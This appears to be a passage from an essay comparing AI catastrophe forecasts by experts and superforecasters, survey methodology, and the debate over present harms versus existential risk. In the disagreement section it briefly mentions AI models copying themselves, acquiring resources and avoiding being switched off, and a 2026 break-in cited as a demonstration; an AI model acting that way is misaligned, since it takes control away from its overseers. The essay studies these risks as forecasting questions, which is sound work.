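Past accuracy doesn't show whether to believe the experts or the superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 of the tournament's questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that the two groups did about equally well overall. Even if one group had been clearly more accurate, that would have been little evidence about its forecasts for 2100, because skill at predicting next year's AI systems may not carry over to predicting whether AI will kill everyone.

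The institute then studied why people disagreed so much. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week project in 2023 with 11 people concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics. The concerned group were all specialists, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their minds. By the end, both groups could summarise each other's arguments well.

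The two groups hardly converged. The median concerned participant initially put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and ended at 20%. The median sceptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%. "Existential catastrophe" included a collapse lasting at least a million years as well as extinction. If we treat the final estimates as chances of extinction, the expected loss is 320 billion WELLBYs for the concerned group and 1.9 billion for the sceptics, so the sceptics would rank loss of meaning first.

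Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants for their disagreement, so the gap between them doesn't represent AI experts in general. It is also not unusual for adversarial collaborations to change few minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of researchers who had worked with their opponents, about 34% of participants reported a change in beliefs, and many called the matter complicated.

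One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. Learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average, but it could still change a ranking. If testers found these abilities, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. In the invented comparison, that takes extinction from 1.6 billion WELLBYs to 16 billion, well above loss of meaning.

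The sceptics gave such a finding only a 1% chance. They tended to distrust long theoretical arguments but said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their views. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is broadly that kind of demonstration, though it doesn't by itself show all three abilities. Asking the same sceptics again would show how much it affected their views.

Some disagreements would remain even if the facts were known. The 22 participants considered a year before 2070 in which the world economy grew by more than 15%. Ten thought this would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no effect. Some reasoned that such growth would mean people had learned to control powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign of how dangerous the systems had become. Each group also said it would learn most if people it already trusted changed their minds.

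### When the harm comes, and what kind

The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or reduce typical wellbeing to below 4 out of 10 within the next thousand years. The concerned group placed most of this risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the centuries. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force deciding the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

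Funders who expect advanced AI to arrive late, as the sceptics do, have a good reason to leave the problem to later generations, who will know more about it, but funders who expect it sooner do not.

The groups also expected different kinds of harm. The survey described two ways typical wellbeing could fall below 4 out of 10 by 2100 without extinction or a halving of the population. People could deliberately use AI to do great harm, for example by running a surveillance state, or AI could lower wellbeing without anyone intending it, for instance through its effects on society.

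| Outcome by 2100 | Median concerned participant | Median sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI causes extinction intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by accident | 3% | 0.01% |
| Very low wellbeing, mainly through misuse | 2% | 4% |
| Very low wellbeing, mainly without human intent | 1% | 2.5% |

The sceptics therefore thought a collapse in wellbeing was far more likely than extinction, while the concerned group thought the reverse. Someone who doubts that AI will kill everyone may have more reason than most to study how it could make life worse. But these are the views of 22 people, and wellbeing could fall that far because of fear or poverty rather than a loss of meaning. The fall would also be much larger than the half-point drop in the invented comparison.

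### How fast AI improves

Experts and superforecasters now differ less about the pace of AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes the spring 2026 round of the institute's regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which also includes members of the public. Experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition required AI that beats very good professionals at most tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at a reasonable cost. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

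Estimates of catastrophic risk depend heavily on how fast AI is assumed to advance. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts how likely it is that, by 2100, there will be an AI-related disaster in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median estimate is 2%. If by then it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the median estimate is 10%.

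Faster progress would probably make loss of meaning more likely too, since AI would take over more roles and people would have less time to adapt. But in the invented comparison, the probability of that loss starts at 30%, so it can rise only a little more than threefold, while the experts' estimate of the chance of catastrophe rises fivefold. Unless the loss also became deeper or longer-lasting, expecting rapid progress would be a reason to favour work on catastrophe.

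No group's median answer is conclusive. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for only about half the variation in their forecasts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty, which would remain even if they all agreed.

### Where values matter most

One way to separate facts from values is to look at the reasons people give. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and early 2026. The models listed the steps in each argument and labelled them as claims about current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions or values. The researchers then compared pairs of optimists and pessimists to see where their reasoning diverged.

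In the debates about extinction, everyone agreed that it would be bad. About two-thirds of the underlying disagreements were about forecasts or causes, and only 11% were about values. In the debates about jobs, forecasts alone accounted for nearly half of the disagreements, and values for 7%.

On human relationships, by contrast, values accounted for about a third of the disagreements. For example, Eugenia Kuyda, who favours AI companions, argued that they can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute her results but questioned whether comfort from an artificial partner was the good that people wanted. More data on loneliness wouldn't resolve their disagreement, just as a survey can't settle the argument between subjectivists and objectivists about a meaningful life.

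Koçak and colleagues had only a small sample of arguments about relationships, and the greater role of values and definitions there could have been due to chance. Podcast guests may also have left some values unspoken, and the models may have missed some of these when filling in unspoken steps. Still, relationships are the closest of the three subjects to loss of meaning, so the result gives some reason to expect that better forecasts would do less to settle the rank of loss of meaning than that of extinction.

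People also disagree about the facts. In the institute's spring survey, 68% of experts and 67% of the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years, compared with 51% of superforecasters. If mattering to others is part of meaning, these groups would differ on how likely its loss is, even before discussing its value.

### Horizons, panels and averages

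The same people can rank a risk very differently depending on how far ahead they look. For its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), the World Economic Forum asked more than 1,300 people to estimate the "likely impact (severity)" of 33 risks. Respondents ranked "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 30th over the next two years and fifth over the next ten, the sharpest rise of any risk.

A government could treat the low rank as a reason to wait when planning its next budget, and the high rank as a reason to start when deciding how to train its future workforce. The report suggests that respondents saw AI's harms as distant, or as parts of more immediate risks such as war and misinformation. The second explanation is another case of one problem being split into several, because AI produces some misinformation, which ranked second over two years.

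The question format also mattered. When respondents had to name the single risk most likely to cause a crisis in 2026, AI ranked eighth, although only 4% chose it. It ranked 30th when they rated every risk for the two years to 2028. Much of the difference probably comes from the format, since it would be odd for people to expect AI to become less dangerous by 2028.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AI forecasting, lists other ways surveys can mislead. They include selection bias, when people with strong views are more likely to take part, and anchoring, when an earlier number influences the answer. The Delphi study of 24 risks may have had both problems.

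The Delphi study's results also look more pessimistic than the institute's. The institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 16% chance of such an event by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe by late 2030 from dangerous capabilities alone. Their financial threshold was the same, but their threshold for deaths was a million instead of 50.

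Part of the difference may come from the choice of average. Saeri and colleagues reported means, which a few very high answers can raise, whereas the institute reported medians. For example, the final estimates of the 11 sceptics in the 2023 project ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, with a median of 0.12% and a mean of about 0.46%. In the invented comparison, extinction ranks below loss of meaning if the median is used (a loss of 1.9 billion WELLBYs) and above it if the mean is used (7.4 billion).

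If each person's estimate deserves equal weight, the mean is usually better for calculating expected harm, because a small chance that the most worried person is right adds a lot to the expected loss. The median better reflects what a typical member of the group thinks, but neither measure corrects for a badly chosen group.

### Present harms or future catastrophe

All these differences appear in a long-running dispute about whether to deal first with the harm AI already does or with the catastrophes it might cause. The Zurich experiments found that the public can worry about both, but funders and legislators have to choose which to put first.

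*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, makes a strong case for putting present harms first. It accepts that long-term risks matter but objects to how longtermists calculate them. We can estimate the chance of a coin landing heads by counting tosses, but we have no such record of how often superintelligence destroys civilisations. A 1% chance of extinction is therefore a personal judgement, even when it comes from a survey of scientists. When longtermists multiply that figure by an enormous future population, the result can outweigh any harm to people now alive.

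The invented comparison supports their worry, because its ranking depends on whether the chance of extinction is closer to 2% or 0.1%, which no experiment can determine. By contrast, if a faulty system wrongly stops 10,000 people's benefits, investigators can find the victims, correct the system and check whether the errors stop.

Those people also have a claim that doesn't depend on the total. Loi and colleagues argue that basic rights are not just another quantity to add up, and that expected-value calculations favour whatever is easiest to count. On this view, a government that owes benefits to 10,000 people can't justify withholding them by pointing to a larger expected gain elsewhere.

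Loi and colleagues' most challenging argument for longtermists is about institutions. Violations of rights can weaken democracy, a weak democracy may be unable to cooperate with other countries, and countries that can't cooperate may fail to stop an existential threat. If this sequence is as plausible as the usual account of AI escaping control, working on present harms could be one of the best ways to protect future generations. But Loi and colleagues concede that the argument needs more research, and a longtermist could accept it without giving up expected-value reasoning.

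They also suspect that talk of extinction suits AI companies because it doesn't threaten their profits. This was more persuasive in 2025, before OpenAI delayed a large training run partly over a catastrophic risk. A company's motives for discussing a danger are also weak evidence of how large the danger is.

The case for putting catastrophe first doesn't depend on counting trillions of future people either. Even in the slow scenario, the institute's median expert gives a 1% chance that an AI-related disaster will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. In a population of 8 billion, that is an expected toll of at least 8 million deaths. The victims would have rights too, and they would include many of the people whom present-day systems already harm.

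Society usually learns from its mistakes, as it did with unsafe cars and medicines, but that requires enough people to survive and enough time to act on the lesson. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that AI has repeatedly advanced faster than experts expected. In a 2021 contest, forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve on two difficult tests, and AI specialists underestimated it even more. In mid-2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, specialists thought AI was years from writing a high-school history essay. If safeguards take years to develop, waiting for a clear warning may mean starting too late.

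This record also supports the critics, because it shows that experts can be badly wrong about AI, and being wrong about speed is not evidence that extinction is likely. But refusing to estimate the probability doesn't avoid the problem, since anyone who budgets nothing for preventing catastrophe is assuming that the chance is negligible or the work is useless. It seems better to use a wide range, such as 0.1% to 2%, and report which rankings change within it.

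A disagreement about values remains. Someone who thinks rights limit the trade-offs we may make will want governments to remedy present violations before they compare totals. A private donor has more freedom because she usually owes no particular victim a remedy. She can also look for work that both camps support. The auditors in her second proposal, for example, would protect citizens from biased or disloyal systems now and make it harder for anyone to use them to seize power later.

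Loss of meaning tends to rank low both among people who focus on present harms and among those who focus on catastrophe. The first group can easily overlook it because it has few documented victims. The second may assume that later generations can fix it, since it leaves humanity alive.
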